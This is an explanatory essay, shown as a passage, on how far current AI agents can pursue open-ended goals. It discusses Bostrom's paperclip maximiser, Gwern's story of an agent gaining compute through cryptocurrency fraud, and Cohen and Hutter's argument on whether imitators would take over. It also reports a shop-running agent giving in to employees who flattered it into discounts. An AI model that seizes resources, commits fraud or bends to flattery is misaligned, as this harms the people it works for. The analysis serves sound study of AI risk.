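# How far current machine learning agents can go in pursuing open-ended goals

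## What current AI agents are and what is in dispute

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) supposed that well-meaning programmers might mistakenly give this goal to a superintelligence, a machine far more able than the best human minds in nearly every field. The machine would then turn the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. *Paperclip Maximizer*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes the steps in between. A machine of roughly human ability might begin by collecting paperclips, earning money to buy them or manufacturing them. It would also improve its own intelligence to make more paperclips, and each improvement would make the next one easier.

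People disagree about the story's lesson. Many readers took it as a warning against giving a machine the wrong instruction. According to the same entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who discussed the idea with Bostrom around 2003, has since said that the intended lesson was about a machine that ends up with an arbitrary goal nobody chose. Both readings assume that the machine would be good at pursuing its goal, an assumption that can now be tested against experience with real systems.

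There are three reasons to doubt that today's AI agents can pursue open-ended goals as far as the superintelligence Bostrom imagined. They learned from records of the past, so they may have no good strategies beyond those that people have already tried and written down. They may fail in situations unlike any they met in training. And they cannot rebuild the hardware they run on, whereas Bostrom expected a superintelligence to produce a still better one through improved hardware and changes to its own source code. The agent he imagined is close to mathematical models of a perfect reasoner, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which ignore the practical limits on computation that real agents face.

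### How developers make an agent

A current agent is built around a neural network, a large mesh of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between these units are called weights, and training adjusts these numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, a network that learns from text reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word). An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly so that the word that actually came next would have had a higher probability. Training thus lowers the average of −log p(next word | preceding words) over the whole collection of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, developers repeat this kind of exercise over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The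 result is the base model, which continues a document the way such documents usually continue.

Developers then train the base model further. Some of this training is more imitation, on examples chosen for the purpose, and some is reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt is scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score may come from human preferences or from a checker, meaning anything that distinguishes good attempts from bad ones without a human judge, such as a proof verifier, a program's test suite or the score in a game. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to this later training and to extra computation when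 models are used.

The attempts a network makes during reinforcement learning are new data that no person recorded. But pretraining shaped the network, and an approach it never tries can't earn a reward. How much this restriction matters is one of the main points in dispute.

### How an agent runs

A trained language model only turns text into more text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in ordinary software, called scaffolding. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as a control loop made up of action, planning, memory and tools, and the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) lists nearly the same parts. In each turn of the loop, the software gives the model its goal, its notes and any new information from outside. The model writes some reasoning and then a request, such as to search the web or send an email. The software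 carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A fixed set of possible actions suits a board game, but *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* argues that it constrains an agent in open-ended settings, where nobody can list in advance everything the agent may need to do. Email and a web browser loosen this constraint considerably, since an email can contain anything.

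A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job exceeds it. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent had tools for keeping notes, on cash balances for example, because the shop's full history would not have fit in the window. Notes are a weak form of memory because they hold only what the agent wrote down, and they help only if the agent consults them and acts on them. After an employee questioned its discounts, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

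An agent can also search by producing many attempts at one problem and keeping the best. This works well where a checker can grade thousands of attempts overnight. A shop has no such checker, because the effects of a price take weeks to appear and nobody can rerun the same month with a different price.

An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works. Developers update models after release by further fine-tuning and by connecting them to databases of recent facts. Between updates, an agent has the same weights in its fifth month on a job as on its first day, and what it has learned is stored in its notes. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has long objected to this way of building AI. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) contrasted today's systems, which learn from human data, with future ones that would keep learning from experience. According to The Decoder, he argues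 that a true learning system must keep renewing its own structure. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls the problem "totally curable", though he helped develop the cure he has in mind.

An agent's computation runs in data centres, on chips that the agent neither made nor owns. Some AI developers use their own machines, and others rent them from specialised providers. A business that deploys an agent usually rents machines indirectly, by paying the developer for access to the model.

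### What "trained on historical data" leaves out

The phrase "trained on historical data" accurately describes pretraining and fine-tuning on recorded examples, but not the other training steps. People who doubt that AI agents can go far often describe them this way.

| Step | Where the information comes from | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Recorded text, images and other data | Yes |
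| Fine-tuning on examples | Examples that people recorded or other models generated | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts and their scores | Yes |
| Tools | The world at the time of use | No |
| Notes | The agent's own experience on the job | No |
| Search | New attempts, graded as they appear | No |

The last column matters as much as the middle one. An agent with fixed weights can receive any amount of new information on the job, but it has to handle it with skills it acquired before the job began.

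### Open-ended goals, new strategies and unfamiliar situations

An open-ended goal has no fixed procedure and no point at which it is complete. "Make this business as profitable as you can" is open-ended, and so is making as many paperclips as possible. "Sort these invoices by date" is not, because it has a fixed procedure and is complete once the invoices are in order. "Win this game of chess" has no fixed procedure, but it ends at checkmate.

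A new strategy is a plan that works and is absent from the system's training data. A random plan is almost certainly absent from the data, but it doesn't qualify because it will almost certainly fail. A plan can also seem original to a reader even though it appears in a trade manual in the training data. For example, the agent in Anthropic's office launched a "Custom Concierge" for pre-orders, but an employee had suggested the idea, and shops took pre-orders long before computers existed. It is also hard to prove that a plan is absent from the training data, because developers disclose little about what the data contains.

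The training distribution, P(x), is how often a system meets situation x in training, and the deployment distribution, Q(x), is how often it meets x in use. Distribution shift means that P(x) and Q(x) differ. It matters because training reduces the average error under P, the sum of P(x) × error(x) over all situations, while the user experiences the average error under Q.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models tend to do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. In a hypothetical example, a model errs on 5% of questions in English and 30% in a rarer language, and its training questions are 95% English and 5% the rarer language. Its average error under P is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30%, or 6.25%. If the same model is used where 90% of questions are in the rarer language, its average error under Q is 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 30%, or 27.5%, only because the mix of questions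 has changed.

A situation x is out of distribution when its probability under the training distribution, P(x), is zero or very small. Read literally, this definition includes nearly every long sentence, since most have never appeared before, yet models handle most of them. They can do this because they learn abstract features that also apply to new inputs. For example, a network trained on enough romantic poetry can recognise a romantic poem that was not in its training data. It is harder to tell which unfamiliar situations break down into familiar parts. Nobody can write out P(x) for a trillion words of text, so researchers usually rely on judgement or tests.

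### A shop as the running example

An owner might tell an AI agent to make a small shop as profitable as it can. Something close to this happened in April 2026, when a start-up called Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent, Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. That goal is less demanding than the one in the example, since Luna could in principle meet it by making one dollar of profit. The tools Luna lists in its own account, in Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, include a bank account, procurement, email, a phone system, a website and hiring. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that in the company's businesses a lead agent generally directs sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages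 and logistics, while people do the physical work.

Anthropic's office shop agent did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Selling goods for more than they cost is a very old practice, so a lack of precedent cannot explain these failures. The doubt about past data applies only once an agent does the ordinary work of a shop well and further profit depends on an idea that no shopkeeper has written down.

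Unfamiliar situations cause trouble much sooner. The customers in Anthropic's office were employees who enjoyed talking the agent into discounts. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too ready to agree. If so, this is a clear case of distribution shift, because a habit that earned high scores in training lost money with haggling customers. Other cases are harder to classify. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that another Andon Labs agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then proposed cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Cafés without stoves may be rare in the training data, but it is just as possible that the agent never checked what equipment it had, which would be a mistake in any café.

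Such mistakes take longer to disappear because the agent's weights are fixed and it can learn only through its notes. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written itself.

The doubt about hardware is relevant to shopkeeping because running the AI costs money. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts that cost at about $20,000 over roughly five months, about as much as the shop took in, and the starting budget shrank by nearly 40% over the same period. Luna cannot design a cheaper chip, but it might still modify itself by rewriting its scaffolding, which is ordinary code, or by retraining its weights. An agent could also acquire more chips of the existing kind. In Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The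 World*, which places the paperclip maximiser among known machine learning techniques, the agent grows powerful by buying cloud computing with the proceeds of a cryptocurrency fraud. However, the story's agent has weights that keep learning while it acts, which current agents normally lack.

Some of the limits on an agent-run shop come from outside the agent. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that AI could already replace a vending-machine business and might need two years for something like Walmart and five for health care. He attributes the differences to regulation and physical unpredictability, not to intelligence. These are one founder's guesses about his own line of business, but the three doubts do not cover his position.

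There are three views of what limits current agents. The first is that a system trained on records of the past can recombine what people have already done but cannot reliably find good strategies missing from those records. The second is that training data is only a starting point, and that reinforcement learning, search and feedback from the world can take an agent beyond anything in the data. The third is that the limits are mainly outside the agent, because experiments take time, physical work needs people or machines to do it, and regulators, rivals and customers respond at their own pace however clever the agent is.

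## The case that learning from past data cannot yield good new strategies

People who hold the first view accept that AI models produce new things, but doubt that learning from past data gives a model any way to tell the good ones from the bad. Richard Sutton made this case in a 2026 talk, "AI Creativity and Discovery". According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as a three-step process in which a system generates different options (variation), tests them (evaluation) and keeps using the ones that work (selective retention). Sutton finds this pattern in evolution, the scientific method, planning, search and reinforcement learning.

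A model trained only to imitate can produce variation, since its answers differ somewhat from run to run. In Sutton's view, it mainly lacks evaluation. It may produce a valuable idea, but "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost". He compares such models' output to the paper in an old researchers' joke, in which the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good.

Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts recorded text, not on whether a plan works. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a particular excellent plan on each attempt. In 10,000 attempts, the chance that the plan appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. If it does appear, a search can find it with a checker that tells good plans from bad ones, but otherwise has no way to pick it out from the rest. A user who asks only once will almost certainly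 get a more ordinary plan.

Sutton's argument understates what a model can learn by imitation, because recorded text contains many evaluations of people's ideas, such as referees' reports, product reviews and accounts of failed businesses. A model that has learned to predict these evaluations can estimate what an experienced person would think of a new plan. However, experienced people are best at judging the kinds of plan they have seen before, so the judgement a model learns from them is likely to be weakest on unfamiliar kinds, which are the ones that matter here.

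Sutton thinks imitation can be very valuable if the copy is faster or cheaper than the original. For example, an agent that ran a shop exactly as a competent shopkeeper would, for a hundredth of the wages, could make a lot of money without any new strategies.

### Einstein and the missing error signal

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, offers a different argument with a similar conclusion. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished:

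- Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Rain raises umbrella sales, and it is raining, so umbrella sales will rise.
- Induction draws a rule from many cases and their results. Umbrella sales rose on each of the last fifty rainy days, so rain raises umbrella sales.
- Abduction guesses at a case, or a new rule, that would explain a surprising result. Umbrella sales jumped on a dry day, so perhaps a film crew is working nearby.

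Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly getting better at deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that produces a new scientific theory. He uses general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a case study against the idea that discovery is a kind of data compression, a search for the shortest program that explains the observations. That idea is associated with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

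When Einstein began working on general relativity in 1907, there was very little left to explain about gravity. Experiments had shown that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on, to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no error to reduce. Zahavy argues that it might well have kept Vulcan as the explanation, because curved space makes the theory more complicated before it makes it simpler.

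Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions. Einstein did not complete that derivation until November 1915. He lost two years because he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann wrongly believed that a nearly correct set of equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity.

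The history fits the claim about error signals less well than Zahavy suggests. Zahavy himself writes that Einstein knew by the summer of 1915 that his draft theory failed to explain Mercury's orbit, and that it was a triumph when his revised equations predicted it that November. Einstein also had a reason to start, because Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance, which clashed with the field theories physicists had developed for electromagnetism. Zahavy concedes that an AI searching the scientific literature for inconsistencies could plausibly find a clash like this. An agent can look for contradictions between accepted theories while it runs, even if its training data on gravity contained no errors to learn from. That leaves the narrower claim that a language model could notice the problem but could not have thought of the equivalence of gravity and acceleration as the solution.

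Zahavy supports this narrower claim by arguing that Einstein arrived at his principle by simulating the physical sensation of falling, a process the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani calls manipulative abduction. Language models, in his view, have only the words that describe falling. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that they can do ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a disease, but denies that they can do the manipulative kind. He proposes giving an AI a simulated world to act in, where it could, for example, cut the lift cable and observe the result.

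Several people have replied that a body is unnecessary. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, give the example of Max Planck. On their account, classical physics implied that a hot body should radiate infinite energy, and in 1900 Planck avoided this result by supposing that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a new constant. He did not rely on any imagined sensation. Balani and Panda also report Zheng-Xin's reply to Zahavy that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. The Planck example is stronger, since Feynman already knew which equations he was trying to reach. But Planck's case doesn't show that anyone can jump without an error signal, because measurements had already contradicted the classical prediction.

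Balani and Panda propose that a system can generate a truly new axiom only if keeping a bad rule carries a physical penalty that rises with the error. A language model with fixed weights faces no such penalty. They cite an experiment by Ahmed Gamal Eldin in which a large Llama model's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar physics problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones, while the spread of its next-word probabilities hardly changed.

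Balani and Panda's supporting theorem is flawed. They conclude that this spread is independent of whether the text is unfamiliar because it depends only on the weights, a fixed setting and the text the model has read. But unfamiliarity is a property of the text, so the spread could depend on it. An agent that reruns a program until its tests pass also uses more computation when it is wrong. Balani and Panda have not tested whether adding a penalty for error would improve a model's hypotheses.

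Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, challenges the embodiment premise with a single counterexample. A model that handles both images and text received a figure from work on the lasting traces that gravitational waves leave. It proposed that the figure had the same mathematical structure as one that cosmologists use to map mass from the distorted images of distant galaxies, and then verified the match. Farmer argues that a good diagram can expose a shared structure without anyone having to feel anything. He describes the episode as a reason to run experiments and not as evidence of a general ability, and he proposes a benchmark with blinded runs and decoys. Even if the episode holds up, the model matched two structures that were already in the literature, which is a real discovery but also the kind of recombination that the first view allows.

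The most careful measurement tests only one part of the jump. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) asked fourteen models to complete partial tables of objects and relations. In the simplest puzzle, one item at each end connects through an unknown middle, and the natural answer is to put a single item there. They then added a rule that a certain operation must move something in the middle without disturbing the connections, and they allowed at most three items in the middle. The only solution has one item that stays where it is and two that swap places.

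Without the extra rules, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials. With the rules, they gave the correct unnatural answer in 159 of 162. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which answer without writing out their reasoning, broke a rule in 2,385 of 2,416 attempts. So the better current models can abandon the natural answer when the rules forbid it. But Shi and colleagues told the models that the natural answer was wrong and what form the replacement should take, while Einstein had to work out both. The puzzles are also easy for ordinary software, which checked the smaller ones exhaustively in about two seconds.

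Zahavy's only reason for saying that a language model could never choose a new axiom is that doing so requires embodiment. Without that premise, he has shown only that models have not been proven to do it, not that they are "structurally incapable" of it. He weakens the premise himself when he limits his proposal to the physical sciences and allows that mathematics may need a different kind of simulation. His case study is also very different from most open-ended goals. An agent running a shop gets an error signal whenever the bank balance falls, and a new strategy for selling drinks does not need new axioms. Zahavy's argument matters more for an agent like Bostrom's, whose plans might eventually depend on undiscovered physics.

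### Familiar problems and hard problems

François Chollet applies the first view to much simpler problems than general relativity. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he writes that a language model's ability to solve a problem "has nothing to do with problem complexity, and everything to do with familiarity". His best-known example is the question of whether ten kilos of steel weigh more than one kilo of feathers. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same, because the internet is full of the trick question in which both weigh one kilo. Chollet says developers later patched this prompt and that they employ more than 25,000 people to find such failures and write better answers.

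His explanation is that a neural network is a curve fitted to data, so it does well between and near those data points and badly elsewhere. To learn to land a rocket on the moon, a network would need at least tens of thousands of trial launches, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few attempts. If this is right, an agent could draft a complicated contract and still mishandle a simple problem in the stockroom that no one had described.

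Chollet thinks intelligence consists of recombination, so he does not share the common complaint that AI models "merely" recombine what people have already done. In his view, nothing is entirely without precedent, and people handle new situations by combining familiar abstractions on the spot. He objects that a plain pretrained model stores useful abstractions but cannot combine them in new ways after training.

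He also thinks this changed in 2024. That year, the leading entries in the contest he had co-founded around his ARC-AGI puzzles all searched for solutions or adjusted their weights during the test. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, then passed the nominal human baseline, and *Deep Learning with Python* credits it with "signs of genuine fluid intelligence". Chollet's remaining objections were that o3 had used an enormous amount of computation, more than $20,000 a puzzle at its best setting, and that it still failed some puzzles people find easy. These objections concern efficiency and reliability, and no longer amount to a claim that models cannot handle anything new. The result of Shi and colleagues also suggests that models can handle something new, since the excluded default answer came back only once in 13,300 attempts.

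Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has not moderated his view in the same way. Zahavy cites his 2022 argument that current systems lack the internal models of the world they would need to reason about physical reality. In September 2026, according to the French outlet Alliancy, LeCun was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that language models can succeed at complex abstract reasoning while failing at simpler tasks that involve physical causes and space. The studies it cites as evidence are from 2020 or earlier, before models learned to reason at length, so they are poor evidence about the agents of 2026.

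### Would an imitator of humans take control?

If imitation keeps a system close to what people have done, that should limit the harm it does as well as the good. Cohen and Hutter make this argument about human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans very badly. An advanced imitator is likely to imitate them well, so it is unlikely to do this.

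Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary, including one they draw from Gwern's story about the paperclip maximiser. In that argument, a model trained to continue text comes to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligence, and it continues the story by taking over the world. In line with the first view, they reply that a human author writing such a story does not know how to take over the world. The author and a system that imitates the author can both describe a takeover in general terms, but neither can produce a plan that would work.

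A second argument is that a learner might settle on "achieve X in the best possible way" because it is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". Cohen and Hutter answer that no human action in the training data looks like that of a planner that would take over the world to ensure it achieves its goal. A learner clever enough to take over would also notice this difference.

The argument depends on the system imitating humans well, including in the situations where it acts. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being one that no human would take, the chance that 1,000 actions in a row are all human-like is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. After the first strange action, the agent is working from a history that no human would have produced, which makes further strange actions more likely. Most of these would be blunders rather than steps towards world domination, so they threaten the agent's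 competence more than they threaten Cohen and Hutter's conclusion. A more serious gap is that their evidence concerns individual people. Nobody has worked at a hundred times normal speed alongside thousands of copies of themselves, so history does not show what that many good imitators could do together.

Cohen and Hutter exclude reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners from their argument about imitation, because these are "trained to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They consider such agents dangerous and want regulators to restrict them. Current agents have learned by both imitation and reinforcement learning, and the more reinforcement learning an agent has had, the less reassuring the argument is.

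### How much of a 2026 agent the argument covers

Sutton makes much the same distinction. He considers several existing AI systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery", including the Go program AlphaGo; AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that software can verify; and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to The Decoder, his criticism covers models that do not evaluate their own output while they run, and a language model can escape it by adding search, tools, verifiers or reinforcement learning. His claim is therefore about learning from recorded examples alone, and almost no agent in 2026 learns only that way.

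Claude Code is a revealing exception because it uses a language model pretrained on text. It can do well because programs either run or fail, which gives the model clear feedback. If the same model managed a shop, it would get much worse feedback despite having the same training.

| Sutton's step | Agent writing a program with tests | Agent running a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Many drafts of the same function | One set of prices at a time |
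| Evaluation | Tests that finish in seconds or minutes | Sales over several weeks, which also depend on weather, rivals and luck |
| Selective retention | Working code stays in the project | Notes, if the agent reads them and acts on them |

An agent running the shop has to rely on its own judgement of a plan before trying it. That judgement comes partly from imitating what people have written and partly from reinforcement learning on tasks that somebody could score. It is still unclear how far it carries over to untried plans in fields without a checker, and this is the part of the first view that matters most for open-ended goals. The slow feedback, though, is not a consequence of learning from past data, since a human shopkeeper has to wait for the same sales figures. The shopkeeper's advantage is that each bad month changes how they think about the next one, while the agent's weights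 stay the same.

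## The case that training data sets no ceiling

People who hold the second view reply that it is possible to learn more from records than their makers knew. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument using the example of Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer who spent the late 1500s recording the positions of the planets. Brahe never found the laws of their motion, but Johannes Kepler later used his records to work out that planets move in ellipses, which helped lead to Newton's theory of gravity.

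A hypothetical model learns only from texts written up to 1601 and has to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes moves backwards across the sky for a while. The model would predict the journal better if it could work out when this would happen, so training would strengthen the parts of the network that did so, even though Brahe could not work it out himself.

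The argument works because Brahe recorded the positions of Mars but did not determine them. A model needs no knowledge beyond the author's to predict a text that contains only the author's opinions. But people also record prices, test results and the weather, which they neither control nor fully understand. For example, a model that learned to predict the daily sales of ten thousand shops from their accounts might pick up facts about customers that no shopkeeper had noticed.

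However, training rewards accurate predictions, which a model can often make without learning the right law. Astronomers before Kepler predicted the position of Mars tolerably well with combinations of circles, and a network could do so by fitting a curve to past positions. That curve would not help predict the path of a new comet, whereas Newton's laws would. A note in the If Anyone Builds It supplement mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. Training also requires errors to correct. Kepler's best circular orbit missed some of Brahe's observations by about a quarter of the width of the full moon, which gave him a reason to abandon circles. Zahavy's point about general relativity was that in 1907 the existing theory of gravity had almost no known errors of this kind.

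The supplement claims only that nothing in principle stops a model trained to predict people from surpassing them. Whether present architectures, training methods and data are adequate is a separate question, and the supplement's answer, drafted in early 2025, was that language models were "not quite there yet". According to a later note, AI systems have since begun to do new mathematics, but their skills do not seem general enough to beat the best people at the most visionary research. The Brahe argument therefore refutes the claim that an imitator can never know more than its sources, but it does not show that current agents know more than theirs.

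### Averaging away other people's mistakes

A model can also outperform the people it imitates without having any information that they all lack. Suppose a shop owner asks three advisers whether to stock a product. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and with eleven such advisers it would be right 92.2% of the time. But if the advisers all make the same mistakes because they learned from the same bad handbook, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

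A model trained on many people's choices can produce the same effect. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with chess. If 60% of players make move A in a position and 40% make move B, an imitator learns to give A a probability of 60%. Choosing moves at random with these probabilities cannot beat the best player, because the expected result is the average of the players' results. But users can lower a setting called the temperature, τ. The model raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales them to add up to one. At τ = 0.1, the probability of move A rises from 60% to 98%. Near zero, the model almost always makes the most popular move, which amounts to a majority vote.

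Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on the text of chess games from the website Lichess, without giving them a board or the rules. They limited one network to games by players rated up to 1000, another to 1300 and another to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, but the one limited to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data. Most of the benefit of the low temperature came from large improvements in a few positions where an ordinary player might have blundered.

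Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest network's data was not varied enough, since the higher-rated groups played less varied moves in common positions. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, and a vote removes those mistakes. The same does not hold between ratings of 1500 and 2000, presumably because players rated 1500 share the same gaps in their knowledge. Three networks are too few to establish this explanation, but it agrees with the arithmetic of the advisers.

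The theory in *Transcendence* also covers people with different specialities. If one adviser knows about tax and another about refrigeration, and each guesses at random outside their own subject, a model trained on their answers can be right about both at low temperature. This would be very useful to a shop, but it would not require any new ideas. Zhang and colleagues say that their result is no evidence of "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". A low temperature even works against new strategies, because the model picks the most common choice and so never picks a plan that almost nobody would choose.

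### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. AlphaGo won the second game with the help of move 37, which several commentators at first took for a mistake. The program estimated that a human player would make that move about once in 10,000 times.

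DeepMind first trained a network in AlphaGo to imitate strong human players by predicting their moves, then improved it by reinforcement learning in games against earlier versions of itself. Another network learned from such games to estimate who would win from any position. During a match, the program searched through possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the imitating network rated as likely, and chose the move that did best in this search. The imitating network gave move 37 a very low probability, but the search found that it led to good positions. AlphaGo thus had a way to evaluate its moves, which Sutton finds missing from pure imitation.

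AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, used no human games. Its network began by playing at random. In each position, a search guided by the network's guesses found better moves than the network chose alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the eventual winner, and the improved network made the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

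The If Anyone Builds It supplement treats the two programs as evidence that human data matters less as a limit than a system's architecture and the computation it can use before it moves. This is hard to dispute for Go, even though people found weaknesses they could exploit in later Go programs. But Go is unusually well suited to learning through self-play. Its rules are fixed and completely known, so a program can play millions of games against itself, and the positions it reaches in a search are ones that could really occur. The rules also determine the winner of every finished game, so nobody has to judge whether an odd strategy was a good one. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because one side always wins and even a beginner's games contain something to reinforce.

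An agent running a shop could practise on simulated customers, but somebody would have to build the simulation, mostly from records of how real customers behaved. A strategy that worked on the simulated customers might only exploit a mistake in the simulation. Past data would then limit the agent through its practice environment, even if the agent had never imitated a shopkeeper.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

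Mathematics and programming are closer to Go because a checker can score answers automatically. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Many of them expected RLVR to give language models new ways of reasoning, as self-play had given AlphaGo Zero new ways of playing. The main objection is that RLVR only makes a model more reliable at things its base model could already do occasionally.

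Researchers test the objection with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves one in 20% of its attempts and the other in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier problem in 90% of its attempts but never solves the harder one.

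| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problem, one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Harder problem, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model solves four times as many problems on the first attempt, but the base model solves more when both get 256 attempts at each. On the sceptical reading, this means training has concentrated the model on solutions it already had and discarded some of the rarer ones.

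Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on the first attempt than their base models, but fewer when given many attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, initially solved 9.9% of its training problems on the first attempt. After 450 steps of reinforcement learning it solved 42.5%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. By contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model at every number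 of attempts.

Yue and colleagues attribute the difference from AlphaGo Zero to the number of possible actions. A Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone, while a language model chooses among many thousands of word fragments, thousands of times in a single answer. A language model that began by choosing at random would almost never produce a correct proof and earn a reward. Pretraining makes sensible attempts likely, but it also keeps them close to what the base model would have written anyway.

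This design is good at showing that an ability was already there. If a base model produces a valid solution in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning did not create the ability to produce it. Some correct answers are lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes and found that most of these problems had at least one sound solution. The design is worse at showing that an ability is absent, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The results also have exceptions. One of the six training algorithms finished slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems, and a trained programming model solved a problem that its base model had missed.

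### What longer training and better tests found

Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve if it runs long enough and covers varied subjects. Yang later retested their model and several others in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (2026).

Yang found two faults in earlier comparisons. First, limits on answer length cut off more answers from base models, which tend to write longer ones. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of room in 30.6% of its answers and its trained version in 12.2%. Second, researchers had judged crossovers by eye or by separate error bars, although the scores at neighbouring values of k come from the same attempts. Yang tested the whole curve at once. At the usual length limits, only one of nine public models narrowly showed a crossover, and none did after a correction for testing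 several models. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. These results do not rule out crossovers, since the test of the ProRL model had only about a one in five chance of detecting a loss of the size Yang estimated.

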